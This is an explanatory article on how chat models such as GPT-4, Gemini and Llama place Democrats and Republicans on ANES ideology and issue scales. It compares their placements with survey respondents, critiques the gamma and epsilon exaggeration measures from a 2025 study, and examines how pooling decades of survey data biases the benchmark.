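# How Language Models Place Democrats and Republicans on Ideological Scales

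## Political stereotypes and how surveys measure them

Two parties dominate politics in the United States, the Democrats on the left and the Republicans on the right. Survey researchers have long asked Americans for their own views on political issues, and since about 1970 they have also asked where people think each party stands. People tend to place the parties further apart than Democrats and Republicans place themselves, and psychologists who study this mismatch treat it as a form of stereotyping.

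A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, and a chatbot built on one will answer a survey question much as it answers any other. Researchers can therefore put the same question to a model and see whether it repeats the human error. The result is not obvious in advance, because the training text contains many partisans' descriptions of their opponents but also poll results, party platforms and political science.

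How a model describes the parties, how it answers when told to be a Democrat or a Republican, and its political lean are three separate things. Its political lean is the side its answers favour when no one has assigned it a party. A model could lean left and still describe both parties accurately.

### The seven-point scales

Much of the human evidence comes from the American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey that has interviewed Americans around national elections since 1948. The pooled file released in February 2026 covers 73,745 people, including 5,521 from the 2024 study (ANES, 2026).

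Its best-known ideology question asks respondents where they would place themselves on a seven-point scale. The points are extremely liberal (1), liberal (2), slightly liberal (3), moderate (4), slightly conservative (5), conservative (6) and extremely conservative (7). According to *Ideological Identification*, a page that collects the wordings, the question also lets respondents decline to place themselves by adding "or haven't you thought much about this?"

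That answer is a self-placement. ANES also asks people to place the Democratic and Republican parties on the same scale, and those answers are called party placements. The difference between the average Democrat's self-placement and the average Republican's is the party gap. The difference between the two party placements is the gap that people perceive.

Other ANES scales label their ends with opposed policies instead of ideologies. On the government services scale, the low end stands for fewer services and lower spending, even in health and education, and the high end for many more services and higher spending. The liberal answer is at the high end of this scale but at the low end of others, so researchers reverse the scoring of some items before comparing them.

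Nearly all of this work judges perceptions of the parties against people's self-placements, which are an imperfect benchmark. The averages leave out people who say they haven't thought about where they stand. When researchers remove the words "liberal" and "conservative" from the question, the most common answer in both parties moves to moderate. ANES warns that moving a question within the interview can have an unknown and possibly large effect. Respondents may also take "the party" to mean its officeholders rather than its voters. Washington Monthly's *The Exaggeration of Political Polarization in America* (2013) points out that a placement far from the average voter could then be correct.

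### Exaggeration and the kernel of truth

Many psychologists use "stereotype" for any belief or expectation about a group. *Of donkeys, elephants, and dehumanization* (2025) uses the word this way and reports how warm and competent 306 students and 361 online participants thought society considers Republicans, Democrats, Libertarians and independents. Such ratings can't be checked for accuracy because no survey measures how warm Republicans actually are.

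Research on party placement needs a narrower definition of a stereotype. Here it means an exaggeration, measured by how far a placement lies beyond the group's average self-placement, in the direction away from the other group. If Republicans average 5.1 on the ideology scale and someone places them at 6, the exaggeration is 0.9. Placing them at 4.5 is also an error, but not an exaggeration, because it makes the parties look more alike.

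Why would people err outwards? An influential answer comes from four economists, Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*. They start from an older idea in psychology, that stereotypes contain a kernel of truth: people take a real difference between groups and enlarge it. What they add is a rule for which differences grow most. When someone thinks about a group, the traits that come to mind first are the distinctive ones, however rare they may be, and those traits then get too much weight. The economists measure distinctiveness, which they call representativeness, with a ratio:

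representativeness of a trait = P(trait | group) / P(trait | other group)

P(trait | group) is the share of the group that has the trait. A ratio of 3 means the trait is three times as common in the group as in the comparison group. For example, people picture Floridians as old because Florida differs most from the rest of the country in its share of people over 65. Yet only about 17% of Floridians are over 65, and the state's age distribution looks much like that of the rest of the country.

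Suppose a town has two parties, the Blues and the Reds, and a poll uses a scale to ask what to do with the library budget.

| Answer | Blues | Reds | Ratio, Reds to Blues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Double it | 12% | 3% | 0.25 |
| 2. Raise it | 25% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 3. Leave it alone | 45% | 45% | 1.00 |
| 4. Trim it | 15% | 22% | 1.47 |
| 5. Close the library | 3% | 10% | 3.33 |

Leaving the budget alone is the most common answer among Reds, and it is just as common among Blues. Closing the library is the most distinctive Red answer, although nine in ten Reds reject it. The true averages are 2.72 for Blues and 3.16 for Reds, a gap of 0.44.

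Suppose an observer weights every answer by its ratio, multiplying each Red percentage by that ratio and rescaling so that the total is 100% again. This is one of several weighting rules that Bordalo and colleagues consider, and the weighting here is fairly strong. The share of Reds who would close the library rises from 10% to about 26%, and the Red average rises to 3.64. The same procedure for the Blues, with the ratio inverted, lowers their average to 2.15. The observer now sees a gap of 1.49, which is in the right direction but more than three times the real one.

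For averages, the theory reduces approximately to one line:

believed average of a group = (1 + γ) × its true average − γ × the other group's true average

Gamma (γ) is the strength of the distortion, with zero meaning that beliefs are accurate. When γ is above zero, each group's believed average moves away from the other group, and the perceived gap is (1 + 2γ) times the true one. Oddly, the formula for one group's believed average includes the other group. If people simply knew where Republicans stood, their answer would not depend on Democrats' views.

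The economists tested that dependence in an experiment about T-shirts. Participants looked for fifteen seconds at 25 cartoon girls next to 25 cartoon boys. In the version they describe, which had 301 participants, the girls always wore 13 purple shirts and 12 green ones. Some participants saw boys with the same mix, while others saw boys in purple and blue, which made green distinctive of the girls without making it more common among them. When no colour was distinctive, 35% of participants wrongly named the rarer colour as the most common. When the rarer colour was distinctive, 46% did. Results were less consistent across the wider set of experiments, with the effect going the predicted way in five of six samples with simple categories like these and in three of five samples with ordered ones. The mechanism therefore looks real but modest, at least for T-shirts.

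### How far off people are

*Perceiving Political Polarization in the United States* (Westfall, Van Boven and colleagues, 2015) is the largest study of the parties themselves. It used more than 20,000 ANES responses on ten issues from 1970 to 2008 to compare the gap that respondents perceived between the parties with the gap between self-identified Democrats and Republicans. Respondents overestimated the difference on the issues as a whole and across the four decades, typically by a factor of two. Both gaps nearly doubled over the period, so the ratio between them stayed about the same. The trend is less certain than the overestimate because ANES asked about some issues, such as urban unrest, school busing and the rights of the accused, only in the 1970s.

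The apparent size of the exaggeration depends on how the data are divided. In *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) used ANES data running to 2020 as the human benchmark for their tests of models. They counted people who lean towards a party as members of it. The table below gives their averages for seven of ten topics, on a scale from 1 (liberal) to 7 (conservative). The two gap columns are simple subtractions.

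| Topic | Democrats' own average | Republicans' own average | Party gap | Democratic Party as placed | Republican Party as placed | Perceived gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal–conservative | 3.46 | 5.11 | 1.65 | 2.95 | 5.19 | 2.24 |
| Health insurance | 3.10 | 4.90 | 1.80 | 2.88 | 5.13 | 2.25 |
| Government services | 3.14 | 4.69 | 1.55 | 2.92 | 4.86 | 1.94 |
| Defense spending | 3.68 | 4.69 | 1.01 | 3.63 | 5.12 | 1.49 |
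| Women's role | 2.56 | 2.83 | 0.27 | 2.95 | 3.74 | 0.79 |
| Rights of the accused | 4.07 | 4.56 | 0.49 | 3.37 | 4.09 | 0.72 |
| Aid to Black Americans | 3.80 | 5.09 | 1.29 | 3.19 | 4.52 | 1.33 |

The perceived gap is wider than the actual one in every row, mostly by a quarter to a half. Only women's role far exceeds that range, and the parties barely differed on it. It isn't clear why these exaggerations are so much smaller than Westfall's, but the later years and different topics may both contribute.

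The table also shows that different mistakes can produce a wide perceived gap. On the liberal–conservative scale, people place the Republican Party almost exactly where Republicans place themselves, so nearly all of the exaggeration comes from placing the Democrats too far to the left. On the rights of the accused, people put both parties too far to the left, and on women's role they put both too far to the right. Westfall and colleagues noticed this pattern and suggested that people centre their guesses on the middle of the scale, with Democrats to the left of it and Republicans to the right. When both parties are actually on the same side of the midpoint, that habit produces an error that has little to do with either party. On aid to Black Americans, people place both parties too far to the left by about the same amount, so the perceived gap is almost exactly right.

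Bordalo and colleagues examined 66 combinations of issue and year from ANES and 45 items from a 2012 study by Graham, Nosek and Haidt. In that study, 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives answered a questionnaire about moral judgement on six-point scales. For each item, some participants gave their own view, others guessed a typical liberal's answer, and others guessed a typical conservative's. Across both sources, the believed difference exceeded the true one in 109 of 111 cases. The average excess was 0.66 points on the moral items and 0.59 on the ANES items.

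How the economists define true positions affects the comparison with Westfall. Even for ANES, they describe these as the positions of self-described liberals and conservatives, while the guesses are about the two parties. Committed liberals and conservatives are presumably further apart than ordinary Democrats and Republicans, so this choice should, if anything, make exaggeration harder to find.

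Two of the moral items show when relying on distinctive answers distorts people's guesses. Asked whether it can never be right to kill a human being, conservatives averaged 2.99, and participants guessed 2.90. Strong disagreement was both the most common and the most distinctive conservative answer, so relying on distinctiveness still produced a close guess. The other item asked how relevant it is to right and wrong whether someone cared for a weak or vulnerable person. Conservatives averaged 4.21, but participants guessed 3.15. The distinctive conservative answers to this item were the dismissive ones at the bottom of the scale, which most conservatives had not chosen.

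Across all the items, people placed conservatives further to the right where the true conservative average was further right and where the true liberal average was further left, as the formula requires. The same held in reverse for beliefs about liberals, although in the ANES data alone that effect was too weak to distinguish from chance. The sizes of the effects fit the formula less well than their directions. The formula requires the weight on a group's own average to exceed 1 by exactly the size of the negative weight on the other group's average, but in the ANES data on conservatives the two weights were 0.98 and −0.86. I would therefore not read much into any precise value of γ. The results better support the general claim that the contrast between groups shapes beliefs about each of them.

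The ratio helps explain which issues people get wrong, but it doesn't show who makes these errors. Westfall and colleagues have better evidence on that. Independents see the smallest gap between the parties. Democrats and Republicans see both parties as more extreme than independents do, and they exaggerate the other party's positions much more than their own party's. Strong partisans perceive a wider gap than weak ones, and people with extreme opinions perceive a wider gap than moderates. People whose extreme opinions match their party, such as firm Democrats with very liberal views, perceive the widest gap. Nearly all of these patterns look the same for Democrats and Republicans.

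The same respondent sees a wider gap between the parties on issues where their own views are extreme than on issues where they are moderate. A habit among some people of using the ends of a scale for everyone, themselves included, therefore cannot fully explain why extreme views go with wider perceived gaps. *Through the Ideology of the Beholder* also found a strong association between citizens' policy views and how they perceive supporters of both parties.

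People who perceive a wide gap are also more likely to vote, give money and try to persuade others. So the Americans who talk most about politics may well be the ones who misjudge it most, though a survey of this kind cannot show whether the perception or the political activity comes first. Researchers have tested the influence of news coverage more directly. Matthew Levendusky and Neil Malhotra found in *Does Media Coverage of Partisan Polarization Affect Political Attitudes* (2017) that coverage of polarization strengthens the belief that the electorate is polarized. It also led people to moderate their own positions but dislike the other party more.

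The errors become much larger when people estimate who makes up each party. The political scientists Douglas Ahler and Gaurav Sood summarised their work on this in Heterodox Academy's *Gut Check*. Republicans guessed that 38% of Democrats are gay, lesbian or bisexual, when the real figure is about 7%. Democrats guessed that 44% of Republicans earn at least $250,000 a year, when about 2% do. Guesses about larger groups were more accurate. Republicans, for example, guessed that 39% of Democrats are Black, when the real figure is 24%.

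High earners make up only 1% or 2% of the population, so neither party could contain many of them. Ahler and Sood argue that people ignore this base rate and judge by how strongly the trait suggests the party. In one experiment, they paid some participants to remember that half of the people who earn this much are Republicans, and others to remember how rare such incomes are. The first group gave the most biased guesses. Anchoring could account for part of that, since one group had just memorised the number 50 and the other the number 1. In another experiment, which avoids this problem, time pressure raised the guesses and a compulsory fifteen-second wait lowered them. This fits the idea that people use a quick mental shortcut, which they can partly correct.

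A simpler explanation for the belief that many Republicans are rich is that people confuse the share of Republicans who are high earners with the share of high earners who are Republican. The second share is 50%, suspiciously close to the 44% that Democrats gave for the first. Bordalo and colleagues reject this kind of mix-up as a general account of stereotypes, citing the belief that the Irish have red hair. Very few of the world's redheads are Irish, so this confusion would make people underestimate how many Irish people have red hair, but they overestimate it. For the income question, the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

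Some evidence seriously challenges the older finding that people misjudge the average partisan. Most of the studies behind that finding had respondents choose a single point, which cannot show within-party spread, the amount by which members of the same party differ from one another. When researchers ask American partisans about the whole range of opinion in each party, the partisans badly underestimate its diversity but show little sign of thinking the average Democrat or Republican is more extreme than they really are. If this result holds up, people's main error is to imagine that all Republicans, or all Democrats, think alike, and part of the exaggeration in the ANES figures comes from how the question is asked.

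### Putting the question to a language model

Researchers get a party placement from a model by putting the survey question in a prompt, the text given to the model, and asking for a number. Jeoung and colleagues adapted the ANES wordings, inserted "Democrats" or "Republicans", and instructed the model to begin its reply with the word "Scale". Their ideology prompt left out the option of not having thought about it. Models usually pick each word partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature, so they repeated every question 20 times and averaged the answers. One model, Llama 2, returned the same number every time on nearly every question, but this is not evidence that it represents all Republicans as agreeing, because repeated runs are not equivalent to separate respondents. To imitate a population, researchers instead give the model many personas, each a description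 of a person to answer as, and pool the answers into a simulated or "silicon" sample. Placements of the same party can also differ between a base model, which has only been trained to continue text, and a chat model, which has been further trained to follow instructions and produce replies that people rate highly.

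## Asking models to place the two parties on election-survey scales

Jeoung and colleagues asked six language models where Democrats and Republicans stand on ten political topics. They compared the answers with where respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES) placed themselves and the parties. Most of the models put the parties much further apart than the respondents did. How much the models exaggerate is less certain, because the study's main measure is unreliable on topics where the parties barely differ, and because the survey figures pool several decades of data.

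### The models and the questions

The six models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, Gemini Pro from Google, Llama 2 and Llama 3 from Meta, and Qwen2.5 from Alibaba. The Llama 3 model had only 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 70 billion for Llama 2 and 72 billion for Qwen2.5. All six are chat models from 2023 or 2024, so newer models may answer differently.

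Nine of the ten topics use seven-point scales. On the jobs question, for example, 1 means the government should see to it that everyone has a job and a good standard of living, and 7 means it should let people get ahead on their own. On urban unrest, 1 means solving poverty and unemployment, and 7 means using all available force. The tenth topic, abortion, has a four-point scale from always legal to never legal. The researchers reversed the scales for government services and abortion so that a higher number always meant a more Republican answer.

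In the human benchmark, the number of Democrats and Republicans who placed themselves on each scale ranges from 7,080 for the rights of the accused to 39,725 for aid to Black Americans. Sampling error in the party averages is therefore tiny compared with the differences between people and models.

GPT-4's answers changed little across repeated runs. It gave the same number in all 20 runs for 13 of its 20 questions (one per party on each of ten topics). Raising its temperature from 0 to 2 made the answers vary more, but its average error for each party changed by only about a tenth of a point. Three people rated a sample of the explanations that four of the models gave for their numbers. They gave scores between 4.3 and 4.6 out of 5 for coherence, and about the same for how well the explanation fitted the number.

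These checks show that the answers are stable, but not how much they depend on the wording, since each topic had a single basic wording. The temperature check puts GPT-4's average error on Republicans at a little under half a point, while the averages in the main results work out to 0.83. The paper does not explain the difference.

### How far apart the models put the parties

The table gives the gap between the two parties on each topic, calculated by subtracting one party's score from the other's, with the largest real gap first. "People" means the survey respondents who placed the parties. Jeoung and colleagues published averages by topic for only four of the six models, and Gemini declined to answer the question on aid to Black Americans.

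| Topic | Party gap | People | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance | 1.80 | 2.25 | 4.00 | 4.60 | 4.00 | 5.20 |
| Liberal–conservative | 1.65 | 2.24 | 2.00 | 3.58 | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Government services | 1.55 | 1.94 | 1.00 | 4.70 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Guaranteed jobs | 1.45 | 1.88 | 4.00 | 4.85 | 3.90 | 5.00 |
| Aid to Black Americans | 1.29 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 4.88 | 3.10 | – |
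| Defense spending | 1.01 | 1.49 | 2.00 | 2.60 | 3.05 | 3.10 |
| Urban unrest | 0.65 | 1.04 | 1.35 | 2.41 | 3.00 | 3.20 |
| Abortion (four-point scale) | 0.50 | 1.47 | 2.00 | 0.85 | 2.45 | 3.00 |
| Rights of the accused | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 3.05 | 2.55 | 2.70 |
| Women's role | 0.27 | 0.79 | 3.00 | 2.60 | 1.85 | 2.40 |

The models overestimated the gap between the parties in 37 of the 39 cases, and gave a wider gap than people did in 35. The paper describes the pattern as holding for every model, but Llama 2 placed the two parties at the same point on the rights of the accused and underestimated the gap on government services.

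Across the nine topics with seven-point scales, people's estimates of the gap between the parties add up to about 1.35 times the real total. Llama 2's add up to 1.9 times the real total, GPT-4's to 2.9 times and GPT-3.5's to 3.3 times. Gemini's add up to 3.2 times the real total on the eight topics it answered.

GPT-4 put Republicans within 0.05 of 6 on five of the nine seven-point topics, and Democrats within 0.05 of 2 on six of them. On the ideology scale, 6 is labeled "conservative" and 2 is labeled "liberal", so GPT-4 may be doing something close to translating the party names into those words and then using the same numbers on other topics. It also placed the two parties at equal or nearly equal distances from the midpoint on four topics. This resembles a habit Westfall and colleagues suspected in people, of putting one party on each side of the middle regardless of where the parties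 really are.

This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 clearly separates topics that divide the parties from topics that do not. Although its gaps are far too large, it ranks them roughly correctly. The four widest are on the four topics with the widest real gaps, and the narrowest is on women's role, where the real gap is also smallest.

Llama 2 was much more erratic. On the ideology question it put Republicans at 5 and Democrats at 3, slightly closer to the real averages than the survey respondents' placements were. On health insurance and guaranteed jobs it put Republicans at 7, the end of the scale, in every run, while Republicans' own averages are 4.90 and 5.11. A single average for Llama 2 therefore combines quite accurate placements with very bad ones.

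### Turning the exaggeration into one number

Jeoung and colleagues summarise each model with γ, the strength of distortion in the formula from Bordalo and colleagues. Applied to Republicans and solved for γ, that formula becomes:

γ = (predicted(R) − actual(R)) / (actual(R) − actual(D))

Here predicted(R) is where a person or model places Republicans, and actual(R) and actual(D) are the average self-placements of Republicans and Democrats. The numerator is how much the placement exaggerates the Republican position, and the denominator is the actual gap between the parties. A γ of 0.5 means the placement overshoots the Republican average by half of that gap. A negative γ means the placement puts Republicans too close to Democrats, or even past them.

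On the liberal–conservative question, Republicans average 5.11 and Democrats 3.46, a gap of 1.65. Survey respondents put Republicans at 5.19, an overshoot of 0.08. Dividing that overshoot by the party gap gives a γ of about 0.05. GPT-4 put Republicans at 6.0, for an overshoot of 0.89 and a γ of 0.54.

The published averages over the ten topics are 0.44 for people, 0.59 for Llama 3, 0.76 for Qwen2.5, 0.86 for Llama 2, 0.89 for GPT-4, and 1.66 for both GPT-3.5 and Gemini. Every model scores higher than people. Jeoung and colleagues take the positive values as support for the kernel of truth.

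This is weaker support than it sounds, because the formula has one unknown and so produces a γ for almost any placement. A positive γ means only that Republicans were placed too far to the right. Bordalo and colleagues ran a harder test by checking, across many questions, whether beliefs about one group move with the true position of the other.

The formula requires the same γ to fit both parties, but on the ideology question no single γ does. The published γ uses only the placement of Republicans, which gives 0.05 for survey respondents and 0.54 for GPT-4. Survey respondents placed Democrats at 2.95, which implies a γ of 0.31, and GPT-4 placed them at 2.0, which implies 0.88. The published γ therefore leaves out half of the evidence, including GPT-4's larger error on this question.

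The omission matters most on women's role. GPT-4 placed Republicans at 2.85, when their real average is 2.83, and its γ is a near-perfect 0.05. But it placed Democrats at 1.0, when their real average is 2.56, which made the gap between the parties nearly seven times the real one. On aid to Black Americans, GPT-4's γ is zero, but its gap is more than twice the real one.

### What happens when the parties barely differ

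Dividing by the party gap inflates γ when the gap is small. On women's role, where the party gap is only 0.27, people placed Republicans 0.91 points too far to the right, and the published γ is 3.26. An error of the same size on the ideology question would give a γ of 0.55.

Without that topic, the human average falls from 0.44 to 0.13. Abortion has the next largest γ, 1.4 on a gap of half a point, and excluding both topics puts the average slightly below zero. Taken literally, that average means people don't exaggerate the Republican position on the other eight topics. They still see too wide a gap between the parties, partly because they place Democrats too far to the left.

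The next table shows the averages recalculated to depend less on any one topic. The median is the middle value of γ across topics, so one huge value can't pull it up. The last column is the total perceived gap divided by the total real gap. It covers both parties and avoids dividing by any small number.

| | Published γ | γ without women's role | Median γ | Perceived gap ÷ real gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
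| People | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 1.3 |
| Llama 2 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 2.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.35 | 3.3 |
| Gemini | 1.66 | 1.61 | 1.48 | 3.2 |

The problem with γ hid part of the difference between people and models. In the published figures, GPT-4 exaggerates about twice as much as people do. Without the women's role scale, its γ is more than seven times theirs. That ratio is also unreliable because the human γ is so close to zero, but all four models have a higher γ than people in every version of the calculation.

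Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 are harder to judge without their averages for each topic. Llama 3's γ averages 0.59 with a standard deviation of 2.19 across topics, and Qwen2.5's averages 0.76 with a standard deviation of 1.75. With so much variation across only ten topics, neither average is clearly different from the human value of 0.44. The evidence that models exaggerate more than people is strong for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini, fairly strong for Llama 2, and weak for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

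There is a deeper reason for the huge values of γ. The formula treats exaggeration as multiplication: if γ is the same on every topic, the perceived gap should be a fixed multiple of the real one and should vanish when the parties agree. The answers look different. A straight line through GPT-4's nine seven-point topics gives, roughly:

GPT-4's gap = 1.8 + 1.3 × the real gap

For people, the line is about 0.35 + 1.0 × the real gap. Both lines rest on only nine points and would shift with a different choice of topics, but GPT-4 seems to add almost two points of disagreement on any topic, and more where the parties really do differ. Because γ divides a roughly constant error by the real gap, it becomes very large when the gap is small. A large γ on women's role is therefore poor evidence of an unusually strong stereotype on that topic.

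GPT-4's gaps between the parties follow the real ones closely from topic to topic, so they contain a kernel of truth. But if the line's constant is real, GPT-4 would place the parties substantially apart even on a question where Democrats and Republicans gave identical answers.

### Measuring the pull of distinctive answers

The second measure, ε (epsilon), is meant to connect the exaggeration to representativeness. It starts from the two answers on a scale that are most distinctive of Republicans. The share of Republicans who gave either answer, divided by the share of Democrats who did, is P. The formulas are:

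predicted(R) = actual(R) + ε(R) × (P − 1)

predicted(D) = actual(D) − ε(D) × (P − 1)

If those two answers are equally common in both parties, P is 1 and distinctiveness cannot shift the placements. P increases as the answers become more typical of Republicans. Each party has its own ε, which is positive when the placement has moved outwards.

In the imaginary town with the library budget, the most distinctive Red answers were to trim the budget and to close the library. 32% of Reds and 18% of Blues chose one of these two answers, so P is 1.78. The observer who overweighted distinctive answers put the Red average at 3.64, when it was 3.16. Dividing that error of 0.48 by 0.78 gives an ε of about 0.6.

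On the ideology scale, the answer most distinctive of Republicans is 6, "conservative", which is 5.86 times as common among Republicans as among Democrats. P − 1 is therefore about 5, and GPT-4's overshoot of 0.89 gives an ε of 0.18.

ε is weaker evidence than its name suggests, because it is the same error as γ divided by a different number. Any placement of Republicans too far to the right gets a positive ε, whether or not distinctive answers caused the error. When two models answer the same question, the one with the higher γ for Republicans also has the higher ε for them. The paper also gives no ε for people, so its conclusion that models rely on representativeness more than people do has to rest on other figures.

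GPT-4's ε for Republicans ranges from 0.01 on aid to Black Americans to 1.82 on abortion. It would be similar on every topic if distinctive answers influenced the model's placements with constant strength. ε also grows very large when the parties give similar answers, because P is then close to 1. For Democrats, GPT-4's ε is 3.93 on women's role and 0.31 on ideology, although the errors on the two topics differ by only a tenth of a point.

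Comparing two topics in the paper's appendix comes closer to testing the mechanism. On ideology, 6 is both the most distinctive Republican answer and the most common, chosen by 37% of Republicans. On defense spending, 6 is again the most distinctive answer, but the most common is 4, in the middle of the scale. The theory predicts more exaggeration on defense, where the distinctive answer is further from typical Republican opinion, and all four models with published averages showed this pattern. GPT-3.5, for example, overshot the Republican average by 0.89 on ideology and 2.01 on defense.

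However, two topics are very few, and GPT-4's result has a simpler explanation. It placed Republicans at 6.0 on ideology and 6.05 on defense, while real Republicans average 5.11 on ideology and 4.69 on defense. Nearly all of the difference in its exaggeration therefore comes from the real Republicans' positions, and a model that answered 6 to every question would pass the same test.

Some of the published ε figures also appear to be wrong. The Republican values are 0.59 for Llama 3 and 0.75 for Qwen2.5, with standard deviations of 2.19 and 1.75. In the γ table, the same models have values of 0.59 and 0.76, with the same standard deviations. Since the two measures divide by different numbers, a match this close is very unlikely to be a coincidence, and the γ results were probably put in the ε table by mistake.

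Other averages disagree with the results by topic. In the summary, GPT-4 has a Republican ε of −0.08, which the paper discusses as an exception to the general pattern. But all ten of GPT-4's values by topic are positive, with an average of 0.68. Llama 2, the other exception, has −0.84 in the summary, but its values by topic average 0.60. The Democratic averages don't match for any of the four models either. The summary figures for ε are therefore not reliable enough to use, though this doesn't affect the placements themselves, which are the strongest part of the study. The paper uses a third measure, κ, mainly to compare prompts that try to reduce stereotyping.

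### Moral questions

The same six models also answered the kind of moral questionnaire that Bordalo and colleagues analysed. This version has 30 items on five themes that psychologists call moral foundations (harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity). Half the items ask how relevant a consideration is to right and wrong, and the other half for agreement with a statement, all on six-point scales. The researchers reversed the scales for harm and fairness so that higher numbers again meant answers more typical of Republicans.

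The benchmark here is much smaller, with 450 Democrats and 266 Republicans from data that Sanaz Talaifar and William Swann published in 2019. Nobody in that dataset guessed how the parties would answer, so these results can show whether models exaggerate, but not whether they exaggerate more than people do.

The average γ was 0.90 for Qwen2.5, 0.60 for GPT-4, 0.45 for Gemini, 0.27 for GPT-3.5, 0.02 for Llama 2 and −0.33 for Llama 3. Most are well below the same models' figures on the political topics. The models overstated Republicans' concern for loyalty and authority the most. GPT-4 put Republicans 1.07 points too high on loyalty and 0.79 too high on authority. On harm, the four larger models with published averages were all within 0.2 points of the Republican average.

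Jeoung and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that Republicans care relatively more about loyalty and authority, which would make those two themes likely subjects for a stereotype. Purity fits this explanation less well. The two parties differ most on purity, by about 0.85 points, yet three of the six models put Republicans slightly or moderately too low on it, and Llama 3 put them far too low.

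Llama 3 placed Republicans between 0.7 and 1.6 points below their real averages on authority, loyalty and purity, the opposite of what the formula predicts. But it also placed Democrats too low on all five themes, and on average by more, and its gap between the parties over the whole questionnaire was still wider than the real one. Llama 3 seems to have used the lower part of the scale for both parties. Because γ covers only Republicans, its negative value isn't evidence that Llama 3 avoids stereotyping the parties or makes them look alike.

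Another reason for some caution about the harm results is that the published list of prompts includes a question about whether some people were treated differently from others under both harm and fairness. If the researchers used the list as printed, part of the harm score measures fairness.

Judging by the published errors, the parties again differ only slightly on these themes, by about 0.3 to 0.85 points, so an ordinary error can produce a large γ. For instance, GPT-4's overshoot on loyalty gives a γ of 2.14. Measured in points, the models' errors on these themes are no larger than many of their errors on the political topics.

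### Fifty years of answers in one average

The survey averages come from the 2022 release of the ANES pooled file, which combines 68,224 interviews from studies conducted between 1948 and 2020. ANES (2022) warned users that question wording had changed over the years. Jeoung and colleagues averaged the answers to each question across every year in which ANES asked it. But the question "Where would you place the Republicans?" doesn't specify a year, and a model will presumably describe the party of recent years.

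The years in which ANES asked these questions differ a great deal by topic. A guide on the ANES website lists the first and last year for eight of the ten topics, though ANES didn't ask every question in every study in between. The codebook entry for urban unrest, which Mebane (2003) reproduces in *VAR CF0528 DEM PARTY -URBAN UNREST 7PT SCALE*, shows placements of the Democratic Party only in 1970, 1972, 1974 and 1976. The guide omits the rights of the accused, but Westfall and colleagues count them among the issues that ANES dropped after the 1970s.

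| Topic | Years asked | Democrats and Republicans in the data | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance | 1970–2024 | 29,464 | 1.80 |
| Liberal–conservative | 1972–2024 | 34,943 | 1.65 |
| Government services | 1982–2024 | 29,476 | 1.55 |
| Guaranteed jobs | 1972–2024 | 36,739 | 1.45 |
| Aid to Black Americans | 1970–2024 | 39,725 | 1.29 |
| Defense spending | 1980–2024 | 25,558 | 1.01 |
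| Urban unrest | 1970–1976 | 7,233 | 0.65 |
| Abortion (four-point scale) | 1980–2024 | 34,952 | 0.50 |
| Rights of the accused | 1970s | 7,080 | 0.49 |
| Women's role | 1972–2008 | 22,077 | 0.27 |

The paper's data stop at 2020, and much of the data is old even on topics that ANES still asks about. About half of all ANES interviews between 1972 and 2020 took place by 1996. The parties have moved apart since the 1970s, so the gap between them in the pooled data is probably smaller than the current gap. Some of the models' apparent exaggeration could be an accurate description of more recent parties.

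Pooling does not affect the human figures in the same way. A respondent in 1976 described the parties of 1976, and that answer is compared with how Democrats and Republicans placed themselves in the same period. The models' answers are compared with self-placements from different years, which biases the comparison between people and models against the models.

The three topics with the smallest gaps on the seven-point scales are also the three that ANES no longer asks about, so this comparison leaves them out. On the remaining six, GPT-4's total gap is 2.5 times the real one, down from 2.9 times, and the gap in people's placements falls to 1.27 times the real one. The real gap today would have to be 2.5 times the pooled average for GPT-4's placements to be correct, and about twice the average for GPT-4 to exaggerate no more than people do.

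Westfall and colleagues found that the real gap nearly doubled between 1970 and 2008. A gap that doubles at a steady pace ends only a third above its average over the period, so pooling could account for the whole difference only if the gap has grown much faster since 2008. Pooling probably explains some of GPT-4's apparent exaggeration but not most of it. It could explain much more for Llama 2, whose total gap on the same six topics is 1.7 times the real one.

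On women's role, all four models with published averages put Democrats at exactly 1, meaning that women should have an equal role with men in business, industry and government. The Democratic average in the data is 2.56, but that figure includes people ANES interviewed in 1972 and nobody it interviewed after 2008. An answer of 1 may well be closer to what Democrats think now. If so, the large error the study records on this topic is mostly an error in the benchmark.

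The meaning of a question can shift too. In 1970, people placed the parties on urban unrest a few years after the riots of the late 1960s, while a model may connect the same words with much more recent protests. The wording of the question on aid to Black Americans has changed several times. The 1980 wording added that help might mean "preferential treatment", and some versions also asked about other minorities. The models received one version, which asked about Black people and referred to minority groups at the ends of its scale.

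Another mismatch is that in 1972, 1974 and 1976, ANES asked people to place the parties on urban unrest only if they had a view of their own on it. The models had to choose a number every time, unless they refused.

The simplest fix would be to compare the models with a single recent survey, or to put a year in the prompt and use that year's averages. The current release from ANES (2026) extends the series to 2024, so the first option is possible for most of the ten topics. Asking people and models about the same thing would also help, since the survey question is about the Democratic and Republican parties, while the models' prompts said "Democrats" and "Republicans".

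## Checking model placements against experts, votes and voters

GPT-4 put "Republicans" at 6 on the ideology scale, while the Republicans who answered the ANES put themselves at 5.11 on average. The difference is an exaggeration only if "Republicans" means ordinary supporters. The word can also mean the party's politicians, who are generally further from the centre than its voters. If GPT-4 was describing the politicians, 6 may be correct, and "stereotype" would be the wrong word for much of the gap.

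### The party and its supporters

The prompts published by Jeoung and colleagues use the words "Democrats" and "Republicans", which can mean either politicians or voters. For example, "the Republicans" in a news story about a blocked bill are members of Congress, while "Republicans" in a story about a poll are voters. The paper's example question uses "the Democratic Party" instead, and if the models received that wording, it is even more natural to read their answers as being about politicians.

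GPT-4's ideology placements are right about politicians only if Republican politicians average 0.89 points to the right of their supporters and Democratic politicians average 1.46 points to the left of theirs. The two groups of politicians would then be 4 points apart, about 2.4 times the distance between their supporters.

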